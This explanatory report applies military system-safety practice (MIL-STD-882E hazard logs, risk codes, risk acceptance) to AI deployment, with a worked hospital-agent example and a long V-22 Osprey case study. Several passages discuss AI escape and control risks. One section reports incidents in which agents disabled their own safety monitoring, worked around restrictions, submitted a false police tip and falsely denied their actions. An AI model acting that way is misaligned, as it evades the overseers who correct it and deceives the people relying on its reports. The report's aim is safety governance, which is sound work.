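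Developers also choose their own thresholds. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out that governments agreed on how much risk was tolerable for nuclear systems but have not done so for AI. The military standard's tables at least come from someone other than the developer. A company could combine the two approaches by treating a hazard as High if it has index 1 with unfinished tasks or if the model has crossed a threshold.

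### Replacing likelihood in the matrix

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, would also drop likelihood for hardware and people. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson suggests replacing it with a rating of how well designers could eliminate or control the hazard. A hazard they can eliminate gets the best rating, and one where they can only limit the damage gets the worst. Engineers usually know more about how well they can control a hazard than about the chance of an accident that has never happened.

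To find out what needs controlling, Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Mutuel maps onto the eight steps of 882E. Analysts decide which losses matter, draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, look for control actions that would be unsafe, and work out how each could come about. An action can be unsafe in four ways:

- **Missing:** the agent doesn't restart a database after maintenance.
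- **Given when it shouldn't be:** the agent shuts down a database that the wards are using.
- **Badly timed:** the agent switches to a new database before the records have finished copying.
- **Wrong in length:** the agent keeps a database locked for an hour instead of a minute.

In every case the agent may be working as its developers intended, so an analysis limited to broken parts would miss the hazard. Mutuel thinks methods like this are a possible approach for AI but not a complete solution.

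A non-binding appendix to MIL-STD-882E contains a cruder version of the same idea. Once the required tasks are done, engineers can rate the risk of a software defect by the number of independent safeguards left between it and a Catastrophic or Critical mishap. The risk is High with no safeguards, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three.

This is easy to use but easy to abuse, since a weak safeguard counts as much as a strong one. If three independent safeguards each fail half the time, one defect in eight gets through. If each fails once in a thousand times, one in a billion does, yet both arrangements are rated Low. The successor's three safeguards might be a monitor, a restricted network and staff who can switch it off. If one stolen administrator's password defeats all three, they aren't independent, and the company should count them as one safeguard at most.

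Replacing likelihood would be a mistake for the agent hazard, because the company has counted the unauthorised changes and would be discarding its best evidence. It has no such evidence for extinction. Leveson's rating would put extinction near the worst end of the scale, since there might be little anyone could do after an escape. The optimist and the pessimist could agree on that without settling how likely an escape is.

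## Reducing hazards, logging them and deciding when they are closed

Once the company has rated a hazard, its engineers have to reduce the risk. MIL-STD-882E ranks measures by how well they usually work, and engineers should move down the ranking only when the better measures are infeasible or don't reduce the risk enough. The table applies the ranking to a fuel line that could leak and start a fire, and to AI.

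| Rank | Measure | Fuel line | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose a design without the hazard | Run the machine on batteries | Give the agent no route to clinical systems |
| 2 | Alter the design so that the mishap is rarer or milder | Move the pipe away from the exhaust | Leave dangerous material out of the training data |
| 3 | Add a feature or device that interrupts the mishap | A valve that shuts when pressure drops | A classifier that blocks dangerous answers |
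| 4 | Add a warning | A leak alarm | A monitor that alerts staff |
| 5 | Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | A monthly inspection | Usage rules |

### Placing AI safeguards in the ranking

Withholding a capability eliminates a hazard only if the mishap can't happen without that capability. An agent can't shut down a drug database it can't reach, so cutting the connection counts as elimination, the standard's first choice. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is usually a design change that only reduces the risk. A model that never saw instructions for growing a pathogen will be less help to an attacker, but it may work out some of the steps from ordinary biology, or use the missing text if somebody pastes it into the prompt.

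Limiting access can mean narrowing what the agent may do, such as letting it archive files but not delete them. That is a design change, because it makes a mistake easier to undo. Limiting access can also mean restricting who may use a model, and then the rank depends on what enforces the restriction. The restriction is an engineered feature if an account system locks strangers out, and a procedure if customers promise in a contract to use the model properly.

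A classifier, here a smaller AI model that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones, is an engineered feature because it works without human action. A monitor that halts the agent automatically has the same rank. If the monitor only alerts staff, it is a warning and won't help much when the agent can delete a database in a second.

Usage rules, staff training and written instructions to the agent come last because they work only if people or the agent follow them. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, the standard advises against relying on procedures and training alone. The company therefore shouldn't sell to hospitals if its only safeguard is a contract clause that forbids connecting the agent to clinical systems.

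### Where refusal training belongs

Developers also train models to refuse certain requests and to stop before certain actions. This looks like a design change, because it alters the product before any customer uses it, it applies to every copy, and the company can measure how often it fails. The training that the standard puts at the bottom of its ranking is the training of people.

The model can still do what it was trained to refuse. Its refusals depend on it recognising the situation, and users keep finding wordings that get around them. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights can often remove the refusals with a little more training. In these respects, training a model to refuse is like training an operator to avoid a lever instead of putting a guard on it.

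The company should probably log refusal training as a design change but treat it as cautiously as a procedure, so that no Catastrophic or Critical hazard depends on it alone. Refusal training also shouldn't move a hazard to the Eliminated level. The rule that no amount of training can do so was written about training people, but the reason for it applies equally to a model that keeps the dangerous ability.

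### Ranking against measurement

The ranking is a rule of thumb, and the standard also requires engineers to estimate how much each measure would reduce the risk. Where the company has good data, as it does for the agent hazard, the estimates should take priority over the ranking. A program that blocks 95% of unauthorised changes is better than a design change that prevents half of them, even though the program ranks lower.

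Nobody has comparable figures for the loss-of-control hazard, so the ranking matters more for that hazard. It puts running the successor on machines with no outside connection above adding another monitor, although nobody can calculate how much safer that would be.

The feasibility condition is the weak point, because in an AI company the dangerous capability is often the one that customers pay for. A team could reject almost every top-ranked measure on grounds of cost or performance. The standard does at least require the log to include the measures engineers identified as well as those they selected, so an official can see what the company rejected before deciding whether to accept the risk.

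Rejecting a measure is sometimes justified. The standard warns that a measure chosen to suit one discipline may create hazards in another. For example, if the company cut the agent off from clinical systems, the agent couldn't restart a drug database that crashed overnight.

### What the log must hold

Every program that follows 882E must keep a hazard tracking system that records at least the hazards, the associated mishaps, the risk assessments, the mitigation measures identified and selected, the status, the verification and the risk acceptances. The optional Task 106 adds fields such as the software version, the cause and the person responsible for action, and requires a history of every change to an entry. Both the contractor and the government can see the log.

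An entry has up to three kinds of risk code. The initial code records the first assessment and never changes, so people can see how far the risk has fallen. The target code is the level the program manager plans to reach. An event code covers event risk, the risk for one specified configuration during one specified event, such as a test or fielding.

Suppose the company takes two measures against the agent hazard. The first is a gate, an ordinary program that blocks any change to a system on the hospital's list of clinical systems unless an administrator has issued an approval code. Auditors visit 40 hospitals and find that the lists include 1,900 of their 2,000 clinical systems, so the company assumes the gate stops 95% of the 73 unauthorised changes a year. The second is a backup copy of the drug doses for the wards. Doctors judge that this cuts the share of changes that kill a patient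 from one in ten to one in a hundred.

73 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0365 expected fatal mishaps a year

The complete entry might look like this. Task 106 also has a field for hazardous materials, which the agent doesn't need.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent makes an unauthorised change to a computer system on which hospital patients depend |
| System | Office agent, hospital edition |
| Subsystem | Tool for changing files and databases |
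| Applicability | Model 4.2 with gate 1.3 |
| Requirements reference | R-12: no change to a clinical system without an administrator's approval |
| System mode | Normal operation, unattended |
| Causal factors | Software: the agent misjudges what a database is for. Human: a hospital leaves a system off its list |
| Effects | Wards lose drug doses or see wrong ones |
| Mishap | A patient gets the wrong dose and dies |
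| Initial risk code | 1A, High: 7.3 expected fatal mishaps a year |
| Target risk code | 1C, High: 0.0073 a year, once the lists cover 99% of clinical systems |
| Event risk code | 1B, High: 0.0365 a year, for one year of service to all 500 hospitals |
| Mitigation measures | Selected: gate 1.3; backup doses. Rejected: no connection to clinical systems (hospitals would lose the service); alert to an administrator (too late to help) |
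| Status | Accepted and monitored; work on the lists continues |
| Verification and validation | Machine-checked proof of the gate; audit of the lists and a backup drill at 40 hospitals |
| Action person | Head of agent engineering, product safety group |
| Risk acceptance | Company's acceptance authority for High risks, with the concurrence of the hospitals' user representative; 2 March 2026; signed memorandum 41-B, safety archive |
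| Management log | 12 January: new entry, 1A. 20 February: gate and backup verified, 1B. 2 March: risk accepted for one year |

The two measures make the mishap 200 times rarer, but the risk is still High. The lists would have to cover 99.9% of clinical systems to bring the expected number down to 0.00073, which counts as Remote and makes the risk Serious. Even then, the rating would stay High under the software rules until the analysis of the model's design and code was finished.

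The proof shows that no command reaches a listed system without a code, and the audit shows how complete the lists are. But nobody has tested whether only one change in a hundred would kill a patient, so that part of the estimate depends on the doctors' judgment.

The 95% may also be too optimistic. Hospitals are likely to forget to list databases with obscure names, which the agent is also most likely to misjudge. If the agent were four times as likely to change an unlisted system as a listed one, almost 13 unauthorised changes a year would get past the gate instead of 3.65, and the code would be 1A again.

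Task 106 requires the log to include the official's title and organisation, but not their name. The name appears in the signed document, and the log only has to give that document's location. A company that wants a named person to answer for the decision should also put the name in the log.

For AI, the log may need to describe causes in more detail. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) proposes a log built around root causes such as biased training data. (It calls these causes "AI hazards", although in 882E they would be causal factors.) The developer can verify a fix for some causes by measurement. For example, a model that has fitted its training data too closely will do noticeably worse on new data. For other causes, such as a poor choice of model, the paper suggests that the developer could document the reasons for the choice. This is weaker evidence than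 a measurement, but a reviewer can still challenge the reasons.

### When an entry stops being active

Task 106 requires a status for each hazard but doesn't list the possible statuses. An entry can stop being active in three ways, and the company should write down the conditions for each before anybody wants to launch.

A hazard counts as eliminated once engineers have confirmed that it is no longer present. Its entry should stay in the log, because a later update might bring the hazard back by restoring a removed connection.

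A hazard is mitigated and verified when the selected measures are in place, evidence shows that they work, and the risk has fallen to its target level. Someone must still formally accept any remaining risk.

The sample entry is accepted and monitored because its risk is above the target, but an official has accepted that risk for a year. Monitoring should include a limit above which the entry is reviewed again. Eight unauthorised changes in a year would be a sensible point for that review, since eight or more would occur in only about 3% of years if the estimate of 3.65 a year is right.

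Labelling all of these "closed" would make a High risk that somebody accepted look the same as a hazard that no longer exists. A team under pressure to close hazards could then get someone to sign off on the risks instead of reducing them. Leaving entries open isn't necessarily safer, since hazards stayed open for years on the V-22 Osprey while people flew in it.

### Which AI hazards could be eliminated

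The company could plausibly eliminate the agent hazard, but the clinical systems would have to be unreachable from every machine the agent uses, and somebody would have to check this at each hospital. Deleting the agent's passwords wouldn't be enough, because an agent working on a hospital's office computers might find a password in a file and use it. The agent could still write a faulty script that an administrator then runs on a clinical system, but that is a different hazard and needs its own entry.

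The loss-of-control hazard can't reach the Eliminated level while the successor is in use. Even without an outside connection, the successor writes software that staff install elsewhere, and it might persuade somebody to help it. Tests can miss a model's abilities, so if an early model tries to escape and seems too weak to succeed, that is a reason to assign a lower probability level, but not Eliminated.

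Destroying every copy of the successor would eliminate the hazard from that system, provided nobody had stolen one, but the company would have to give up the product. Otherwise, the extinction entry can stop being active only if a person signs to accept the risk. The company also couldn't monitor that risk by counting mishaps, so it would have to count earlier steps, such as attempts to get past the controls.

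### What developers publish

Frontier developers already publish some of this information. The system card released with a new model describes the company's tests and safeguards. A risk report explains how a model might cause a catastrophe and why the company considers the risk low enough. Incident accounts describe what a model did.

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents…*, 2026). A week earlier, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

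| Log field | System cards and risk reports | Incident accounts |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Usually | Usually the model |
| Hazard | Dangers the company looked for | Events that happened |
| Cause | Partly | Sometimes |
| Severity and probability | Usually capability levels or a judgment in words | Usually only the actual effects |
| Measures selected | Usually | Sometimes |
| Measures rejected | Rarely | Rarely |
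| Verification | Test results | Rarely |
| Signed acceptance of the remaining risk | Rarely | Rarely |

Anthropic's account supplies the hazard log with the system mode (evaluations and internal use) and the effects, which the company called minimal. It also supplies a measure, the suspension of live internet access for all of Anthropic's internal evaluations. This measure belongs at the top of the ranking because a model with no connection can't act on a real website. But a suspension can end, so the log would need to record who may end it and on what evidence.

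The cause is harder to fill in. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that two OpenAI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. Until someone finds the cause, an engineer can't show that a fix addresses it. One of the agents also falsely denied what it had done, so a company shouldn't use an agent's account as verification.

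Nineteen cases aren't enough to work out a probability either, because the rate depends on how many tasks the agents carried out. Incident accounts also cover only what has already gone wrong, whereas a hazard log should include dangers that haven't caused any harm yet, such as extinction, which could never be logged from an incident account.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip…* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website in July 2026, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Shared access to a log would have shortened only the part of the delay that came after someone at the company noticed.

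Publishing a complete log would show attackers which safeguards are weakest. MIL-STD-882E gives the government access to the log, with controls on the data, but doesn't require publication. A developer could give a regulator or an independent auditor the same kind of access. An outsider who could see the rejected measures and the signatures would learn much more than the public does from a system card.

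### A proposed incident program for the Defense Department

Congress has considered a program that would collect some of these records for military AI. Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a May 2026 draft of the annual defense policy bill, would have the department report, track, analyse and remedy AI incidents and vulnerabilities in one place. The law firm Wiley writes in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) that no federal program currently monitors AI incidents comprehensively.

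The draft defines an incident more broadly than the standard defines a mishap. Its definition includes unintended harm, operation outside approved limits, a material loss of performance, and behaviour that could foreseeably have caused significant harm. If a military hospital used the agent and a nurse noticed a wrong dose in time, that would probably count as an incident. Reports of such near misses would help engineers estimate how often an unauthorised change leads to a death.

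A designated official would decide whether each report needed a response across the department, within one program or only locally. For department-wide matters, the draft requires a written corrective action plan and validation that any measures in the plan are in place before operational use continues. This condition is useful but weaker than the 882E requirement, which also covers whether the measures work. The section doesn't require anyone to rate severity and probability or to accept the remaining risk, so the reporting program would supplement a hazard log, not replace it.

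Wiley's lawyers point out that the draft doesn't make clear who would have to report. It protects people who report in good faith from retaliation "on the basis of that report alone", which the lawyers consider less security than contractors may hope for. They also suggest that contractors may become reluctant to share unfinished models with the government.

Another section of the House Armed Services Committee draft sets a goal of making AI systems available on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. A program office could open a hazard log in that time but would struggle to verify many of the mitigation measures for a Catastrophic hazard.

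Section 1501 covers only AI within the Defense Department, so it wouldn't apply to the company's civilian hospitals. A separate U.S. House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, would require certain AI model developers to submit reports to the Secretary of Commerce.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the House passed the defense bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, eight days after the Senate's version failed to get enough votes to begin debate. Most Democrats opposed both bills because of the war in Iran, as Lee reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). The House also attached a disputed voting bill to its version. It could consider up to 320 amendments on the floor, so Section 1501 may have changed since May.

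The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the House and Senate armed services committees on 6 October, which suggests the committees were still working on the bill then. Since the 1970s, annual defense authorization bills have become law on average 45 days after the fiscal year begins, around mid-November. No record of a final version had appeared by early December.

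## Who accepts risk in the Defense Department, and how they have done it

When engineers have reduced a risk as far as they can, someone has to accept what remains. MIL-STD-882E requires this but leaves the choice of official to Defense Department policy. The current rule is in paragraph 3.6.e of DoDI 5000.88, the 2020 instruction that makes the 882E method compulsory. It sets three tiers of officials, from the program manager up to the component acquisition executive, and also lets the defense acquisition executive, the department's senior acquisition official, accept High risks.

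The lead systems engineer has to document the acceptance before the program exposes anyone to the hazard. For Medium and Low risks, the program manager accepts the risk, so the engineer has to make sure that their own boss has signed. Serious and High risks get more attention, because program reviews and fielding decisions have to cover their status.

When several services share a system, officials from the service that leads the program accept the system's risks. On the V-22 Osprey, for example, a Navy official can accept a risk to Air Force crews.

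### New titles and new pressures

In November 2025, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that the department would reorganise its program executive offices under portfolio acquisition executives, who each oversee a group of related programs. (The Department of Defense has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) Authority will run directly from the program manager to the portfolio acquisition executive, whom Hegseth called "the single accountable official" (Lopez, 2026, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*).

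The Air Force retitled all its program executive officers as portfolio acquisition executives on 4 July 2026. AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026), a notice for users of an Air Force process guide, treats the two titles as synonymous until policy changes. In September 2026 the Department of War's official list, *DoW Instructions*, still showed the instruction's November 2020 text with no amendments. Because that text refers to the program executive officer's "level", a portfolio acquisition executive can accept Serious risks without a change to the wording.

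The reform could still affect how freely people sign risk acceptances. The Air Force has delegated to the same executives most decisions about whether a program may enter its next phase, so one person may both accept a Serious risk and decide whether the program goes ahead. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* also makes technical experts accountable to program leaders. The department argues that too many technical authorities without enough expertise have caused delays and cost overruns, and it still expects the experts to enforce good engineering practice. But an engineer will find it harder to insist that a risk is Serious when reporting to a program leader who wants a lower rating.

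The strategy would also reward program managers who take risks that turn out well. This passage is probably about schedules and new technology, but the same incentive applies to accident risks. If a manager skips a safety test to save six months and accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal accident, the gamble will succeed 999 times in 1,000. A better policy would reward people for sound decisions, including decisions to wait.

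One of the proposals is to keep program managers in their jobs longer. The department admits that it has often moved them on sooner than its own policies allow. Longer tenures should make their signatures more meaningful, because a manager who expects to still be in the job when a hazard causes trouble has more reason to fix it.

### Why senior officials accept the bigger risks

An older Department of the Navy instruction calls for risk acceptance at a management level consistent with the potential mishap risk. A program manager controls one program and has a deadline. A component acquisition executive has more choices than signing or missing the deadline, because this official can weigh the program against others, ask for more money, or question whether the service needs the system yet. Asking a senior official to sign also takes time and causes the program some embarrassment, which gives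 the staff a reason to reduce the risk instead.

The disadvantage is that senior officials usually know less about the hazard. They depend on a summary from people who want the risk accepted, and they may have twenty minutes to read it.

The contractor identifies hazards, rates them and proposes fixes, but the government accepts the risk, because its personnel will use the equipment and it decides whether the mission is worth the danger. A contractor paid on delivery would have a financial interest in accepting the risk. Government officials aren't neutral either, since their careers may depend on fielding the system, but they don't profit from its sale.

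Under the standard, a risk is acceptable if the appropriate authority is willing to accept it, so nobody can show that an official accepted an unacceptable risk. An investigator could still show that the wrong person signed, that the signature came late or that the risk estimate was bad. This flexibility has some value, because a commander in a war may sensibly accept a danger that would be absurd to accept in training. But it also lets a program follow the procedure perfectly while operating a dangerous aircraft for decades.

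### The V-22 Osprey

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward and flies like an aeroplane. In June 2025 the Marine Corps had 348, the Air Force 52 and the Navy 29. Four crashes since 2022 have killed 20 service members.

Two reviews of the Osprey came out on 12 December 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Osprey Aircraft* (2025). Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which manages the aircraft for all three services through a joint program office, published the other. NAVAIR had begun its review in September 2023, after three of the four fatal crashes.

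The program office had made 79 system safety risk assessments since 2010. Moldafsky (2026), in *Osprey Aircraft*, testimony that a GAO director gave to two House subcommittees, explains where they stood in June 2025:

| Status | Number | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 45 | The office had completed its mitigations and accepted the remaining risk |
| Open | 19 | The office had identified the risk but not yet analysed it or responded with a mitigation |
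| Monitor | 15 | The office was watching for trends before it decided on a response |

Six of the 15 in the last row were general dangers of military flying, such as bird strikes, which the office had accepted for the life of the program. Excluding those six leaves 28 unresolved risks from the Osprey itself. Their median age was about nine years, and 17 had been unresolved for six to 14 years.

Officials may have accepted some of the risks in the 34 unresolved assessments, because they can accept a risk temporarily while engineers work on a permanent fix. The program office accepted the risk of bird strikes, for example, and sensibly kept it on its list. But the rule requires an official to accept a risk before people are exposed to it, and crews were flying the whole time. It is hard to see how an official could have meaningfully accepted a risk that nobody had analysed.

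### Catastrophic and Serious

In MIL-STD-882E, "catastrophic" is a severity category and "serious" is a risk level, but press accounts of the Osprey often treat them as synonyms. The Air Current (2025), an aviation news site, gives the codes for the unresolved risks in NAVAIR's review. NAVAIR writes the severity category in Roman numerals, so its I-D is the same as 1D in the standard.

| Code | Severity | Risk level | Unresolved | Lowest official who may accept |
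|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-D | Catastrophic | Serious | 12 | Program executive officer's level |
| I-E | Catastrophic | Medium | 16 | Program manager |
| II-C | Critical | Serious | 1 | Program executive officer's level |

NAVAIR counted 28 unresolved risks that could destroy an aircraft or kill people, and under the current rule a program manager could accept 16 of them. GAO also counted 28, but apparently not the same ones. *Services aren't sharing information on longtime Osprey problems* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that GAO's list included eight Serious risks that were potentially Catastrophic, with a median age of ten years, and 18 Medium risks that were either Catastrophic or Critical, with a median age of nearly nine. NAVAIR's list contains some risks that officials had already accepted, such as damage to the cabin in a crash, which may explain part of the difference.

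The Osprey had more unresolved risks coded I-D than any other aircraft in the Navy's fleet. The F-35 had more unresolved Catastrophic risks in total, but only two were I-D. Comparing the aircraft only by their number of Catastrophic risks would make the F-35 look more dangerous.

Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025) quotes NAVAIR's finding that known but insufficiently mitigated risks led to catastrophic outcomes in five of the Osprey's 12 most serious mishaps of the previous four years. Six of the 12 risks coded I-D had caused 74 events in flight over the life of the program, three of them catastrophic. Engineers had therefore correctly identified and logged what could go wrong, but the risks remained unresolved.

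### The gears

Each of the Osprey's rotors has a gearbox. Some of the steel in the gears contains inclusions, bits of foreign material that weaken the metal and can start a crack. In November 2023 a gearbox failed on an Air Force Osprey off the coast of Japan, and all eight people on board died. Investigators thought a crack in a gear had probably started the failure, though they could not be certain what had caused the crack.

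| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2006 | The manufacturing defect dates from this year, according to NAVAIR's review |
| 2007 | The Marine Corps puts the Osprey into service |
| 2011 | NAVAIR and the manufacturer, Bell Boeing, know about inclusions in the steel |
| 2013 | A gear fails in flight for the first time because of an inclusion |
| November 2023 | Eight people die off Japan |
| December 2023 | The military grounds every Osprey |
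| March 2024 | The program office formally assesses and accepts the risk, and flights resume |
| November 2024 | An inclusion causes another gear failure, and the aircraft lands safely |
| 2033 | Target date for replacing the gears across the fleet |

An Associated Press story in Newsday (2025) gives the date of the acceptance, which came 17 years after the aircraft entered service and about four months after the crash. Flights resumed the same month, so the acceptance was probably part of the decision to fly again. According to AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, the standard requires a new acceptance when field data reveal a new hazard, so the first failure in flight should have led to one in 2013.

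It is less clear how much analysis had already been done. The dates of 2011 and 2013 come from The Air Current's *Flawed metal & failed communication*, and a later article in the same publication reports that unpublished risk assessments showed NAVAIR had known about the danger for more than a decade. GAO's testimony also refers to earlier assessments of the gearbox, which the program office had not shared with the people flying the aircraft. These accounts are consistent with the March 2024 date if the earlier assessments covered only part of the problem or never went to an official for acceptance. Either way, the Air Force could not adapt its training or emergency procedures to a danger it hadn't heard about.

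The replacement gears are made from steel that the manufacturer melts three times instead of twice, which leaves fewer inclusions. A risk assessment of December 2024 estimated that this would reduce the risk of inclusion-related failures by 85%, but that catastrophic failures would still happen more than once in a million flight hours. If 15% of the original rate is more than one in a million, the original rate must have been above 6.7 in a million:

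1 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 6.7

The assessment concluded that the risk would stay Serious "for the foreseeable future" whatever the program did. A fix that prevents more than four out of five failures is well worth having, even though it changes neither the risk assessment code nor the required signature.

### The clutch

The program office followed the procedure more closely with the Osprey's other well-known defect, but people still died. A clutch in the drive system can slip and then suddenly re-engage, sending a surge of power through the transmission. Crews first saw this in 2010, and the program classified it as I-D, a Serious risk. Engineers redesigned the clutch, ran tests, and updated the crews' instructions and simulators.

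NAVAIR found that the Osprey program hadn't fully understood how the part between the engine and the gearbox was failing, so its measures did little to prevent the worst outcome. In June 2022 the defect destroyed a Marine Corps Osprey in California and killed all five Marines on board. Until 2023, the program did not limit how many hours the part could stay in service. A complete fleet-wide fix is due in 2034, 24 years after the first event.

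The rating was correct, and having a senior official sign would not have supplied the missing knowledge. But an official who had to renew the acceptance every year might have asked why the surges were still happening.

### Why the fixes took so long

The three services use the Osprey for different missions, and NAVAIR found that they also have different priorities and tolerate different levels of risk. They didn't hold a joint conference on the aircraft and its emergency procedures between 2020 and 2025. When NAVAIR and the program office tightened their supervision of safety fixes in 2024, they concentrated on the Navy and Marine Corps versions. The documents that GAO reviewed did not include the Air Force, whose crew had died off Japan.

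Officials also told GAO that they lacked clear priorities, agreement from the offices that would have to pay, and steady funding for difficult engineering work. Signing to accept a risk does not provide the money for a new gearbox. Between 2020 and 2024, only about half of the Navy's and Air Force's Ospreys were fit for a mission on average, and taking aircraft out of service to fit new parts would have left commanders with even fewer in the short term.

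According to NAVAIR, reviews of the Osprey in 2001, 2009 and 2017 had no way of tracking whether anyone carried out their recommendations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with Every Planned V-22 Fix* reports that the Navy explored a midlife upgrade of the aircraft in 2015 but did not follow through. Program managers also change during that time. If each stays for three or four years, a risk that has been open for nine years has had at least three managers.

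The services had no standard for cumulative risk, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *NAVAIR Affirms Osprey Safety* (2025), so nobody had to accept the total risk. NAVAIR checked the Osprey strictly against airworthiness standards when it first certified the design, but did not regularly check whether the risks accumulated since then were still compatible with the certificate.

The largest gap was probably that the formal process left out risks from personnel and training. Squadrons told the program office that their biggest safety worries included overworked maintenance crews and inexperienced aircrew. The office ruled these out of scope because each service manages its own personnel and training, so nobody analysed them as risks. Yet GAO found that 138 of the 242 causes reported for serious Osprey accidents were human error during operations, and 73 were parts failures.

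The program office chose this exclusion, although MIL-STD-882E directs engineers to consider interfaces with people. The hazard from a gearbox includes the chance that a tired mechanic fits it badly, as well as the chance that the steel fails.

### Airworthy under controls

NAVAIR (2025) nevertheless reaffirmed that the Osprey was airworthy "under established controls" and could continue to operate safely. The controls include extra restrictions on aircraft with new gears, because most failures from inclusions happen early in a gear's life. NAVAIR also issued 32 recommendations, and its commander, Vice Admiral John Dougherty, said it was strengthening its airworthiness controls to set clear risk thresholds. The standard lacks such thresholds.

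An aircraft can be airworthy under controls while its Serious risks remain, provided officials consider the remaining danger tolerable when crews follow the restrictions. It may still be less safe than other aircraft. The Air Current points out that more than one Catastrophic failure per million flight hours is a much higher rate than regulators tolerate when they first certify almost any civil or military aircraft.

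Accident rates support some concern. The Marine Corps averaged 8.58 serious Osprey accidents per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal years 2015 to 2022 and 13.93 in the next two years. The Air Force's average rose from 50.58 to 88.74. Some caution is warranted because GAO counts $600,000 of damage with no injuries as a serious accident, and the Air Force flies so few Ospreys that a handful of accidents can change its rate a lot.

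*Putting the Osprey in the Dock* (2025), an article on the defense analysis website SLDinfo, strongly criticizes GAO's analysis, arguing that adding up accidents with very different causes makes them look like a property of the aircraft. A pilot's mistake and a cracked gear need different remedies, and a high total doesn't show which would help. This is a reasonable warning about the rates, though GAO also published a breakdown of causes.

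SLDinfo also objects that GAO distinguishes too sharply between risks from the system and risks from maintenance, training and workload. But the program office, not GAO, kept the second group out of its assessments. GAO recommended bringing the two groups together, so it and SLDinfo seem to want much the same thing on this point.

The Defense Department agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations, which include an oversight structure for resolving known risks on time and a process for sharing safety information among the services. In July 2026, seven months later, GAO still listed all five as open. Some of NAVAIR's recommendations have progressed faster. Program executive officers must now review all of a program's risks every year, and crews get an annual briefing on open risks.

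### Officials who refused a risk

Officials sometimes refuse to accept a risk, as they have with the Osprey. The military grounded the whole fleet for more than three months after the crash off Japan. It grounded part of the fleet again after the gear failure of November 2024, which hurt nobody. The second decision is more encouraging because officials acted without waiting for another fatal crash.

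Tests in 2015 showed that the F-35's ejection seat could break a light pilot's neck. The F-35 program office and the services refused the risk for pilots under 136 pounds, barring them from flying the aircraft, but accepted it for pilots between 136 and 165 pounds. In the annual report for fiscal year 2015, the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation wrote that the program office rated the risk to this second group as Serious, with a 23% probability of death, and that the basis for accepting it was unknown.

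Measured per ejection, a 23% chance of death would be Frequent, and therefore High, by the standard's example figures. Ejections are rare, so the program office presumably measured the risk over flying hours, which would lower the rating and the rank of the official who had to sign. That may have been fair, but a main purpose of risk acceptance is to leave a record that others can check, and it failed at that if the Pentagon's chief tester couldn't find out why officials had accepted the risk. The Air Force lifted the weight restriction in 2017, after engineers introduced a lighter helmet, a head support and a switch that delays the parachute for light pilots.

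The KC-46, a tanker aircraft that also carries cargo and passengers, is a simpler case. In September 2019 the Air Force found that locks holding cargo to the floor had opened during a flight. Nobody was hurt, and no load broke free. The head of Air Mobility Command, General Maryanne Miller, barred the aircraft from carrying cargo or passengers until Boeing fixed the locks. Boeing supplied a new design, and the Air Force lifted the restriction that December.

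This refusal was easier than it would have been for the Osprey because the cause was obvious, the repair was fairly quick, and the tanker could still do some of its work in the meantime. It also helped that the official who refused commanded the people at risk and did not run the program buying the aircraft.

The F-22 case shows how hard it is to keep refusing a risk when nobody knows its cause. The Air Force grounded the fleet in May 2011 after several pilots showed symptoms of oxygen shortage. It returned the aircraft to service in September with extra inspections and medical monitoring, although investigators had not found the cause. More pilots reported symptoms. In 2012 the Air Force traced much of the trouble to a valve that inflated the pilots' pressure vests when it shouldn't have, making breathing harder.

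The decision to resume flying in 2011 was defensible, since an air force can't keep its best fighter grounded indefinitely. But the officials who made it accepted a risk they couldn't explain, and they relied on monitoring to catch what they had missed. Developers of AI models often face the same choice after a model misbehaves.

### How much protection a signature gives

An audit of signed risk acceptances would be more informative than any of these cases. Auditors could sample systems in service and compare when engineers first recognised each hazard, when people were first exposed to it and when an official accepted the risk. They could then check whether the official had the right rank and whether the risk estimate matched the data available at the time. Only one acceptance has a public date, and it came after eight deaths. GAO's work on the Osprey measured the age and status of the assessments,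 but did not count how many acceptances came late or from the wrong level.

The Osprey case is fairly strong evidence that requiring a signature doesn't ensure that anyone signs on time. The procedure doesn't physically stop an aircraft from taking off without the signature. It works only if someone formally records a known defect and sends the entry to the right official, and busy program office staff can put that off for years without ever deciding to break the rule.

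The clutch shows that a correct risk rating doesn't force anyone to repair the part. Once an official accepts a risk, the program may legally continue to run it, and pressure to pay for a fix can fall. That is a reason to attach conditions to the acceptance, such as an end date, a budget for the permanent fix and a number of further incidents that would ground the aircraft. Acceptance is still needed, because somebody has to decide whether to fly while the engineers work.

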